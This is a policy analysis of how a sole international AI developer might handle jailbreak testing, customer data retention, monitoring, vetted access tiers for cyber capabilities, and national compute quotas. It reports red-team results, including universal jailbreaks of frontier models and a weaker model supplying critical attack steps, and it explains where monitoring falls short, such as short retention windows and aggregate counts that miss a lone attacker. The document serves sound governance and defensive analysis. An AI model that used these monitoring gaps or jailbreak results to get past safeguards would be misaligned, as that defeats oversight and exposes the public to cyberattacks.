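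Fable 5's bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI got further in less time. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that AISI built a jailbreak for single questions about software flaws within a few hours and extended it to harmful tasks of several steps after about two days. AISI did not get the model to complete a full, long attack. It cautioned that its testing window was compressed and its methods were new to this setting, so these times can't be used to compare Fable with other models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. This is probably the test that The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes as taking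 about six hours.

For the newer Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports several outside tests.

| Tester | Work done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests, on tasks that required a working attack on a known flaw | No working attack from Fable alone; four with help from a weaker model |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that could be turned into a weapon |
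| Gray Swan | Automated attacker, 24 pieces of code with known flaws | Flaws identified, which the rules allow; no working attack |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacker, 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information for two dual-use questions |

The four successes at Trajectory Labs matter most for a sole developer. Anthropic's policy allowed each answer Fable gave, and the other model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well on their own, which would make Fable's contribution small. But models below the legal ceiling would stay on the open market, so users of the sole developer's API would always have access to a second model, and testing the frontier model alone would not show what they could do with both.

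Some protection also depends on how a customer connects. In tests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, with the production filters off, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful single requests through the bare API. The figure rose to 99.53% in Anthropic's chat application because its system prompt includes safety instructions. A system prompt is text that a service places before every conversation. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%. A sole developer whose customers mostly build their own software on the API would do well to add such instructions itself.

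Most of these figures come from the developers or from testers they hired. Anthropic, which doesn't claim that its safeguards are unbreakable, aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. This requires people or software to keep monitoring what users ask.

### Who may read what governments ask?

When a ministry uses the model to check its software, the API log contains its source code and a list of unrepaired flaws. A drug firm's log may contain molecules it has not patented. Today such records are spread over several companies. A sole developer would hold them for every government and firm that uses a frontier model, and some of its staff would come from those governments' rivals. A single thief, or one member state with too much influence over the developer, could learn the secrets of many users.

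Companies already disagree about how much customer data they need to keep. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default required business customers of its most capable models to let it store requests and answers for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as espionage campaigns, show up only across many requests. Only a small set of approved reviewers can read stored conversations, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Axios quotes Anthropic as admitting that the rule could hurt its business if competitors don't follow. A sole developer wouldn't risk losing customers to competitors by storing more, so its members would have to set the limits on retention in the treaty.

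Short retention reduces how much a single theft can reveal. But a developer that keeps records for 30 days never sees more than a third of an evenly spaced 90-day campaign at once. It also can't search old traffic after discovering a new kind of attack, except for records it had already flagged and kept. With no retention, it can see even less of a campaign. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the existing safety systems compatible with zero retention judge each interaction separately. A 30-day limit also helps the ministry less than it might expect, because a spy needs to read the list of unrepaired flaws only once.

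With aggregated monitoring, staff would see totals instead of conversations, such as how many requests concerned software flaws and how many the filters blocked. Anthropic did something similar to measure false alarms, using a language model to grade a sample of traffic and a privacy-preserving method to combine the results. Totals help staff adjust filters and notice sudden surges. They are poor for finding a single attacker, because ten dangerous requests are hard to notice among ten million, and a total doesn't identify which account to close. Separate totals for each account would detect more, but could expose sensitive information, such as a sudden tripling in a defence ministry's questions about its own network.

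Encrypted processing could preserve more of the ability to detect misuse. Requests would be decrypted only inside protected hardware that the operator can't look into, and the safety checks would run there too. The hardware would also give users cryptographic evidence of which software it is running, a process called remote attestation. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, has a similar aim. According to Axios, the system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls.

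Automated checks can then examine as much as before, so the main loss is that people can investigate less. A signal defined for known kinds of misuse may miss a new kind, and nobody at the developer can read the conversations to check. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. If the system wrongly blocked the ministry, staff could not see why unless the ministry showed them the request. Each improvement to a filter would also change the software that users had verified, so urgent repairs might have to wait.

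Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system that stores monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Customers can also choose to use their own encryption keys and fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, and they pay their cloud provider for storing and moving the data. Until the system is ready, some eligible customers may use Fable with no data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the real-time filters still apply to these customers and that the company can withdraw the arrangement.

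Customer-held records work well when the customer is honest and the danger is a criminal with a stolen key, but badly when a government customer is itself misusing the model, because it controls the evidence. A sole developer could require storage in which nobody can delete or alter a record unnoticed, and suspend the riskier capabilities of any account that refuses to open its records after a serious warning. A government customer would have to agree in advance who may demand to see its records and on what grounds, but could otherwise keep them private.

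## Who should get the more dangerous capabilities, and how are they vetted?

Searching for software flaws, as the health ministry wants to do, is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it, but a criminal with the same model could have found the bug and kept it secret.

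Attackers and defenders still need some of the same capabilities after a flaw is discovered. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. Attackers need exploits to break in, but defenders also write them to prove that a suspected flaw is real and to decide which of several hundred to fix first. Biology has the same problem, since a drug firm may need to know how a toxin enters a cell to block it.

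Defenders and attackers may send identical requests, so the developer has to look at who is asking. The usual approach is to offer a filtered public tier and a second tier with looser filters for users the developer has vetted.

Safeguards on the public tier don't have to make it much worse at other tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Mythos, the model for vetted users, with Fable 5.2, the same model with public safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

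### How Anthropic went from 50 partners to three vetted tiers

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In April 2026 it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use in total.

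In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The announcement didn't name them, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

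A week later Anthropic released its next model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three vetted tiers, open to applications from security professionals since 6 October. All three include the Mythos models but relax different safeguards. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Red Team Access also covers writing exploits and running authorised break-in tests. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Every tier bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. None relaxes the biology safeguards, for which there is a separate programme for life scientists.

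Early partners reported large benefits. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These counts depend partly on how well Mythos judges severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 reported open-source software flaws that Mythos had rated serious. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the rating.

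### OpenAI's larger programme and its limits on Astra

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership arrangement for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, SecurityBrief US reported. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview at the time. Users in OpenAI's highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could examine compiled software without its source code.

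In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the filters around the model, which can block ordinary defensive work, but keeps the model's trained refusals. Red gives access to models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on sensitive requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%. Because Blue barely raises the completion rate for these requests, vetting matters far more for Red than for Blue.

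GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore limited Astra's advanced cyber use to a small group of testers at first. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

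OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue afterwards, but according to its current help pages, most Blue users get Astra with its standard safeguards. OpenAI reserves the version with looser safeguards for organisations with Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, requires separate approval on top of Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
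| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business registration; secure login; frequent key changes |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Exploits and authorised break-in tests | Evidence of past security work; background checks; company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems | The same security controls and more; review with the US government |
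| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | Identity and intended use; a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and flaw research | Review of the organisation, its intended use and its security capabilities |

OpenAI's *Daybreak* also reports that work on 65 open-source projects produced 1,885 findings and 661 fixes, of which maintainers accepted 458. The accepted fixes are better evidence of benefit than the findings, because attackers can still use a flaw that nobody repairs. Neither company can say how many attacks its programme prevented.

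### The case for giving defenders access first

Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. If defenders get the capability first, they can fix flaws before attackers find them. Their fixes can also protect people who never use the model. When Microsoft repairs Windows, every customer who installs the update is safer. This is a good reason to give access first to organisations whose software many others depend on.

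Defenders gain more from a head start if they can quickly repair the flaws they find. By late May, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Many of the rest were still within the customary 90 days for a repair, and Anthropic thought its count of fixes was probably too low. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Past a certain point, giving more people a flaw-finding model mostly adds to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. The money spent on wider access would then do more good paying for repairs.

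### The case that it favours the well connected

Selective access also gives its recipients a commercial advantage. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), success in cybersecurity used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, but now depends partly on access to models. Anthropic's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security companies that had to wait for access.

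Early members can also keep their advantage. Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier, while a new applicant must show which tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access. The evidence required for Red Team Access is sensible but easier for an established firm to produce. An in-house team can use a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty that has paid outside researchers for at least a year. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so some honest applicants cannot qualify however good their evidence.

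Both companies have tried to reach smaller defenders. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. A subsidy doesn't help a small hospital much if nobody there knows how to use the model, but the hospital could still use a product that returns only results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes one that scans a customer's code with Mythos and suggests fixes, without letting the customer give Mythos other instructions. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar route through security companies.

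These products carry less risk than direct access, though a thief could still submit stolen source code and receive a list of its flaws. The products still weaken the argument that only large organisations can use a dangerous capability safely. A sole developer could offer results to almost every hospital and reserve direct access for users who need to experiment. When direct access is scarce, favouring a large software company makes much more sense if its repairs protect many other people than if access mainly improves the products it sells.

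### What vetting gets wrong, and what the mistakes cost

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a capability, 100 of them are malicious, and vetting rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones. It would admit 5 malicious users and turn away 4,995 honest people. About 98% of those rejected would be honest, because so few applicants are malicious.

Whether this is a good result depends on how much harm one user can do. Let *b* be the extra benefit that an honest user gets from the capability, compared with staying in the public tier, and let *h* be the extra harm that a malicious user can do with it. Vetting admits 94,905 honest users, so its net benefit is

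94,905*b* − 5*h*.

Admitting all 100,000 applicants would give 99,900*b* − 100*h*. Vetting is better than admitting everyone if *h* is more than about 53 times *b*, and better than admitting nobody if *h* is less than about 19,000 times *b*. The developer should open the capability to everyone if *h* is below that range and withhold it from everyone if *h* is above it.

A stricter check might stop 99% of malicious applicants but reject 30% of honest ones. It would admit one malicious user and 69,930 honest ones. The table assumes that each honest user gains $10,000, and gives the net benefit in millions of dollars.

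| Harm one malicious user can do | Admit everyone | Vetting | Stricter vetting | Admit nobody | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 989 | 949 | 699 | 0 | Everyone |
| $1 million | 899 | 944 | 698 | 0 | Vetting |
| $100 million | −9,001 | 449 | 599 | 0 | Stricter vetting |
| $1 billion | −99,001 | −4,051 | −301 | 0 | Nobody |

The best choice differs in every row even though the applicants are the same, so it makes sense to have several vetted tiers, with stricter checks for more dangerous work. A product that returns only results also helps, because it reduces *h* and so lets the developer safely admit more people with the same checks.

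The calculation leaves out stolen accounts. If thieves took over one in 10,000 of the 94,910 accounts each year, nine or ten attackers would get in that way, about twice as many as the vetting missed. A physical security key may therefore do as much good as a more thorough background check. Limiting the number of users in each organisation also helps, because every extra user is another account to steal.

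Repeated applications are another weakness. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and aims to decide Defense Access applications within two days. If a malicious applicant had an independent 5% chance each time, 14 attempts would give a 51% chance of success within about four months. The attempts wouldn't be independent if the developer kept records of earlier applications and compared new ones with them, because a forged passport that failed once should then fail again.

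### Who vets a government?

Much of vetting a private applicant is establishing who they are. When a defence ministry applies, the developer already knows who it is and needs to find out how it will use the capabilities. The same ministry may want them both to protect hospitals and to spy on rivals.

Anthropic's criteria show how difficult vetting is. A government team that wants Red Team Access must name its leader, state its size and give some evidence of skill. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems has approved each test in advance. An intelligence service willing to lie about its targets can meet these conditions as easily as an honest team can. It could also apply in disguise by setting up a testing company with a genuine registration, certified staff and a year of real customers.

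*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025.

Anthropic reviews applicants for its most sensitive tier together with the US government. An American company can defend this choice because the US government has intelligence about foreign applicants that the company lacks. An international developer couldn't let one member country vet the rest. If the United States did the vetting, other members would suspect it of rejecting them for political reasons, and nobody independent would be vetting the United States.

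The developer could rely less on trust by approving a specific use instead of a whole government. A health ministry might register its hospital systems and use the model only against those, through servers that block connections to anything else. That would keep the model itself from attacking another country. But a Windows flaw that the ministry finds on its own computers also exists on rival countries' computers, and its government's intelligence service could write an exploit without the model's help.

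For software that several countries use, the developer could therefore send every serious finding to the maintainer as well as to the ministry. Once people had installed the fix, the finding would no longer be useful as a secret weapon, but if the maintainer is close to its home government, that government would learn of the finding too. This approach would be harder to apply to military software that only one country uses. For that software, the developer might offer every member suggested repairs but no exploits, on the same terms. Some governments would reject those terms, and the developer would be wise to accept their refusal, because vetting cannot guarantee the intentions of a state that has good reasons to attack.

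### When should a capability move to another tier?

A company can keep a capability restricted only while its rivals lack it. Once someone publishes the weights of a model that can do the same work, the restriction does little to stop attackers but still hinders defenders. RUSI reports that some open-weight models are approaching the frontier in cybersecurity tests, though the best closed models are still better at the hardest exploit work.

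Companies also have commercial reasons to widen access, and can do so quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic went from limiting the model to a handful of organisations to releasing a public version in less than three months. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company had strong enough safeguards for a public release, and on 2 June that it had yet to develop them. It released Fable 5 on 9 June. The public version blocked the riskiest work, but Anthropic had not said in either post what test result would show that the safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI's condition for widening access to Astra was similarly vague. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company wanted to be confident the model had "the right calibration".

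A sole developer would be under less pressure to widen access, and might leave a restriction in place for years after the reason for it had gone. To prevent this, the body could publish the conditions for moving each capability to a wider tier, together with a date for the decision. For a model that finds software flaws, the conditions might be that

- expert testers have spent a stated number of hours trying to defeat the safeguards and failed;
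- maintainers have fixed a stated share of the serious flaws that current users found;
- misuse in the current tier has stayed below a stated rate.

As of May, open-source maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic reported to them, so requiring, say, 80% to be fixed first would have delayed a wider release. The body could skip these conditions if models below the ceiling could already do nearly the same work, because withholding the capability would then protect very little.

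*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) suggests that a scientific panel under the United Nations should review which AI systems a treaty covers on a fixed schedule. The same panel could review access tiers. For cybersecurity, a review every six months would be reasonable, given how fast the models are changing.

A review date achieves little if the body can ignore it. For capabilities with moderate risks, the restriction could lapse unless the body votes to renew it, so the body couldn't extend it by delaying the vote. Automatic lapse would be reckless for a capability that could help someone make a pandemic virus. That restriction should stay in place if the vote is late, but the members should have to explain the delay publicly.

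Moving a capability back to a narrower tier needs a faster procedure than widening access. This might be necessary after testers discover a new jailbreak or an ability they had missed, or after an attack is traced to approved users. An official could impose the restriction immediately for two weeks while a panel decides whether to extend it. Where possible, the official should suspend one function or group of users instead of the whole service, so that a health ministry doesn't lose its referral system because of a problem with exploits. Even a quick restriction can't take back exploits that users have already written, which is a good reason to widen access in small steps.

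Each new model also needs a fresh decision about who gets access. OpenAI gives some Daybreak Blue users the looser version of GPT-6 Astra if their organisation has Red approval, but for GPT-6.2 Astra it requires Red approval and activation for the request itself. A sole developer could limit each new model to a narrow tier until the tests had been repeated, because a user who was safe with the old model might be able to do much more harm with the new one.

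### Who sets the rules, and can a rejected user appeal?

RUSI asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. It contrasts the EU's AI Act, which gives officials published powers to request information and evaluate models, with a US executive order of June 2026. Under that order, companies voluntarily give the US government access to some models before anyone else. The threshold for which models are covered is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the government is applying the rule fairly.

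Anthropic published its new tiers in October, after RUSI's criticism, and they address part of it. Applicants can now see what evidence they need, how long a review should take and which activities Anthropic forbids. Anthropic gives them access to any lower tier they qualify for while it considers them for a higher one. But Anthropic still writes the rules itself, and can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation. Rejected applicants can reapply, but the page lists no way to appeal to anyone else.

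OpenAI publishes the general factors it considers, including identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, but it is less open about individual decisions. It says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. When a technical error in OpenAI's process affected some Daybreak Blue accounts, the company apologised, removed their access and told the users to apply again, with no guarantee that they would get it back.

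A sole developer's users would have no other supplier, so they would need stronger protections, starting with who makes the rules. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could probably set the vetting standards alone. It would be fairer for members to decide by a larger majority how much risk to accept, and for a technical panel to assign capabilities to tiers on that basis. A separate office would vet applicants, so that access wouldn't be decided by officials who want to sell it or whose governments want to keep a lead.

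The office should publish its criteria and give reasons for each refusal, withholding only a few details, such as how it spots forged documents. Refusals based on intelligence from a member state are harder to handle, because the drug firm can't answer evidence it isn't allowed to see, and the state may be protecting one of the firm's competitors. The appeal panel could appoint an independent lawyer with security clearance to examine the evidence and argue the firm's side.

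Appeals also let in some malicious users. Suppose everyone rejected in the earlier example appeals, and the panel admits 80% of the honest applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. The panel would restore access to 3,996 honest people and let in about five more attackers, doubling the number of attackers with access. With a benefit of $10,000 per honest user, the appeals are worthwhile only if each attacker does less than about $8.4 million of harm. For more dangerous capabilities, the panel would need better evidence than the original reviewers had, perhaps from a visit to the applicant's laboratory or a supervised trial period.

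## How could computing capacity for running the models be divided among member states?

Vetting determines which capabilities a health ministry may use. To know how many referrals the model will process for it on a busy day, the ministry also needs an inference quota, which is a guaranteed share of the developer's capacity for running models. Neither MAGIC nor Intelsat for AGI sets such a quota, so a treaty would have to start by choosing a unit to measure it in.

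### Tokens, chip time or money

A quota in tokens limits how much text goes into and comes out of the model. A quota in accelerator-hours gives the user time on the specialised chips that run the model. One accelerator-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. A spending quota is a sum of money the user can spend at the developer's prices.

Suppose one accelerator handles a million tokens an hour and costs $2 an hour, and the model needs 1,000 tokens for each hospital referral. An allocation of a billion tokens, 1,000 accelerator-hours or $2,000 would then cover a million referrals. The table shows how many referrals each allocation covers after the model becomes twice as efficient, or starts writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

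| Change | 1 billion tokens | 1,000 accelerator-hours | $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Twice as efficient, price per token halved | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Twice as efficient, price per token unchanged | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reasoning four times as long | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Twice as efficient with the lower price, and longer reasoning | 250,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

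If the quota is set in tokens, the developer keeps the benefit of a more efficient model, because the same million referrals now take 500 accelerator-hours instead of 1,000. If it is set in accelerator-hours, the ministry gets the benefit. If it is set in money, who benefits depends on the price, which a sole developer can set without competition.

With longer reasoning, all three quotas cover fewer answers, but the extra tokens may be worthwhile. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites evidence that more computation at the time of use improves results in mathematics and general reasoning. A ministry with a small quota might have to choose between quick answers on every referral and careful answers on a quarter of them. If the quota counted only the visible answer,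 the ministry could have careful answers on every referral, but the developer would have to supply four times as much chip time.

Accelerator-hours are probably the best unit for a treaty because they measure what is scarce. They also let a member use some of its hours to run a smaller model of its own. But an hour on a new chip can do much more than an hour on an old one. EuroHPC, the partnership behind Europe's shared supercomputers, deals with this by listing hours separately for each machine in its calls for proposals. A sole developer could convert everything into hours on one reference chip, and publish how many tokens each model can process in one such hour so that members' ministries could plan.

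Members would also need to agree on what the quota is a share of. If a state is entitled to 10% of the chips that serve users, and the developer moves half of those chips to training a new model, the state's 10% share provides half as much computing capacity as before. The treaty could prevent this by setting a minimum number of chips that must serve users.

### Dividing 1,000 units among three states

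Take a developer with 1,000 units of capacity that holds back 100 for emergencies. State A has 300 million people and pays 60% of the budget, B has 100 million and pays 30%, and C has 600 million and pays 10%. If *cᵢ* is a state's share of contributions, *pᵢ* its share of the population and *w* the weight that members give to population, its quota is

900 × [(1 − *w*) × *cᵢ* + *w* × *pᵢ*].

| Rule | A | B | C |
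|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution (*w* = 0) | 540 | 270 | 90 |
| By population (*w* = 1) | 270 | 90 | 540 |
| Equal shares | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Half contribution, half population (*w* = ½) | 405 | 180 | 315 |
| The half-and-half quota per million people | 1.35 | 1.8 | 0.525 |

Dividing by contribution would give each person in B 18 times as much as each person in C. Dividing by population would give everyone the same amount, but A would pay for 60% of the system and receive 30% of the quotas, and might prefer not to join. Dividing equally among states would favour small countries far too much. If a fourth state with one million people joined, it would get 225 units.

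The half-and-half rule reduces the gap between B and C from a factor of 18 to about 3.4. Even a state that paid nothing would get 0.45 units per million people, half the average, because half the capacity is allocated by population. C gets more than three times what it would under the contribution rule.

B gets the most capacity per person, but it also gives up the most per person compared with the contribution rule. It gives up 90 units, or 0.9 per million people, while A gives up 135 units, or 0.45 per million. It is hard to say whether B has a fair complaint without knowing how rich it is. If B's 30% is a smaller share of its national income than C's 10% is of C's, then C is making the larger sacrifice.

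Contributions could also depend on how much a member benefits from the body. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) gives the examples of the International Maritime Organization, which charges states by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization, which charges them by their share of trade. The equivalent here would be to charge each state for the computing capacity it uses.

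### What Intelsat, EuroHPC and CERN do

Member states could invest in computing capacity in proportion to their use of it, as members of the original Intelsat did with satellites. Its founding treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), made each member's share of the investment match its percentage of all members' use, subject to a small minimum. Intelsat recalculated the shares every year from recent charges, so a country whose telephone traffic grew had to put in more capital. All users paid the same rate for the same type of service. International public telecommunications had priority. Specialised services could use the satellites only if public service didn't suffer, and that rule excluded military services.

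If A, B and C made 50%, 40% and 10% of the requests, they would fund the machines in those proportions, and no state would need a quota as long as the developer built enough capacity in time. Intelsat's demand was easier to meet, though, because people can spend only so many hours on the telephone. Software can send requests to a model day and night, so A could use up almost any amount of new capacity. Intelsat's investment shares also determined votes on its board. Under the same rule, C would pay little because it used little, but it would also have little influence over how much capacity the developer built.

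Protection for poorer users has proved hard to maintain. *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that Intelsat still had to serve customers in poor countries that depended heavily on its satellites after it was privatised. Its former members kept a small organisation, ITSO, to check that it did. ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) notes that the contract covering these customers is no longer in force and calls for new measures to keep the service going. A minimum quota of computing capacity for poorer members would be safer in the treaty than in a contract that can run out.

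EuroHPC allocates capacity by competition. It has 35 member states and a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024). The EU pays €3 billion of this, the participating countries a similar amount and private partners €900 million. The EU's share of each supercomputer's capacity depends on how much it contributed to the machine, according to ENCCS (2021), Sweden's supercomputing competence centre. PRACE, an association of European computing centres, gives that share as 35% to 50%. The national side keeps the rest.

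The EU doesn't divide its portion into national quotas. Researchers, public authorities and companies in eligible countries propose projects, and independent experts choose among them. The December 2023 access policy allowed regular projects up to 70% of the time, very large ones up to 50% on the biggest machines, and AI and data-intensive work up to 20%. These limits add up to more than 100%, so they don't guarantee any category a share. A newer category, AI for Science, can have up to 25% of EuroHPC's share, according to a presentation from the ADR Association (2025).

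A competition takes time. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech national supercomputing centre, lists these waits:

| Type of access | Decision within | Length of access |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 3 weeks | 12 months |
| AI for Science and collaborative projects | 1 month | 6 months |
| Regular | 4 months | 12 months |
| Extreme scale | 6 months | 12 months |

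This could suit the drug firm if it had one large research project, but not the health ministry, whose hospitals need answers today and will still need them in 13 months. Experts also can't judge ten million referrals one by one. Countries with strong universities would probably win most of the time, which is acceptable for a research facility but not for a body whose members gave up building their own models. A sole developer could keep a modest pool for competitive research and put most of its capacity into national quotas.

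The EU's newer plans for "AI gigafactories" are closer to a quota. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) explains that the EU can now own a share of these sites' computing time and pass it on to startups. The Council of the EU describes an arrangement in which EuroHPC and member states buy the time jointly. A government can therefore have a right to computing time without owning the building or the chips.

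Curl reports that each member of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has one vote regardless of what it pays. During the Greek debt crisis in 2011, CERN agreed to suspend Greece's fees for a time instead of expelling it. If A, B and C had one vote each, B and C could outvote A on the quota formula even though A pays more than both of them together, so A would probably insist on a veto. CERN's data is also easier to share than computing capacity, because many institutes can analyse the same recorded particle collisions. When the model processes a referral in C, A gets no benefit and can't use that chip time for its own work.

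### Should a firm apply to its own government?

A national quota naturally gives the government control over who in the country gets capacity. Intelsat used a similar system, in which each country named one telephone company, usually state-owned, to represent it. The United States chose a private firm, Comsat, and American companies that wanted Intelsat's capacity had to buy it from Comsat.

The US communications regulator, the FCC, ended that arrangement with *Direct Access to the INTELSAT System* (1999), which let American companies buy from Intelsat at the rates Comsat paid, plus a 5.58% surcharge to Comsat for its costs as the national representative. Ninety-four other member countries already allowed direct purchases. The FCC concluded that the companies would save between 10% and 71% on Comsat's prices. But its *Availability of Intelsat Space Segment Capacity* (2000) found that direct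 customers still had too little opportunity to get the capacity they needed, and the FCC told Comsat to negotiate with them.

A government that controlled all access to the sole developer's models could overcharge for it or, worse, favour a drug firm with connections in the ministry or refuse access to a newspaper that criticises the government. But if every firm and individual could draw on the national quota directly, the largest companies might use so much of it that little is left for hospitals.

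One compromise would be to divide each quota in two. The government would assign one part to public services. Firms and individuals would apply for the other part, at published prices, to the developer, which would have to vet them for the riskier capabilities anyway. The drug firm might still try to use C's spare capacity by registering a small office there. To prevent this, the developer could count each request against the quota of the country where the firm's researchers work.

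### Busy hours, spare capacity and emergencies

A yearly quota doesn't guarantee that a state will have enough capacity at its busiest hour. Suppose each state uses its full quota over the year, but its use at the busiest hour is twice its average. If all three states' busiest hours coincided, they would need 1,800 units from a system with 1,000. Differences in time zone reduce the overlap, because it may be night in A during working hours in C. Delaying less urgent requests also helps. A forecast of next month's vaccine demand can run overnight, but a doctor with a patient in the room needs an answer immediately. A quota should therefore state both the total for the year and the capacity that the user can count on at any moment.

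The developer can't store chip time, so any accelerator-hour that nobody uses is lost. It would be better to lend a state's idle capacity to other members, for work that can stop at short notice, than to cut that state's quota. If states lost quota for leaving capacity unused, officials would run pointless requests to protect next year's share.

Permanent spare capacity raises the question of whether members may resell it. Suppose each unit costs $10 million a year to supply, so that the whole system costs $10 billion, of which C pays $1 billion. C has 315 units but can use only 115. If it sold the other 200 at cost, it would receive $2 billion, twice its contribution. The buyers would most likely be A and B, which already pay for 90% of the system and would be paying for part of it again. Resale would therefore turn the quota into a cash transfer, which may be what C needs, but A and B should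 know that they are agreeing to one.

C's government might also sell capacity that its hospitals could have used and spend the money on something else. Requiring every state to keep a minimum amount for public services would limit this. Private resale could also transfer capacity to someone who failed the vetting. If states could sell only to the developer, the developer could offer the units to other members under their existing access tiers, so buying more capacity would never give a user access to more dangerous capabilities.

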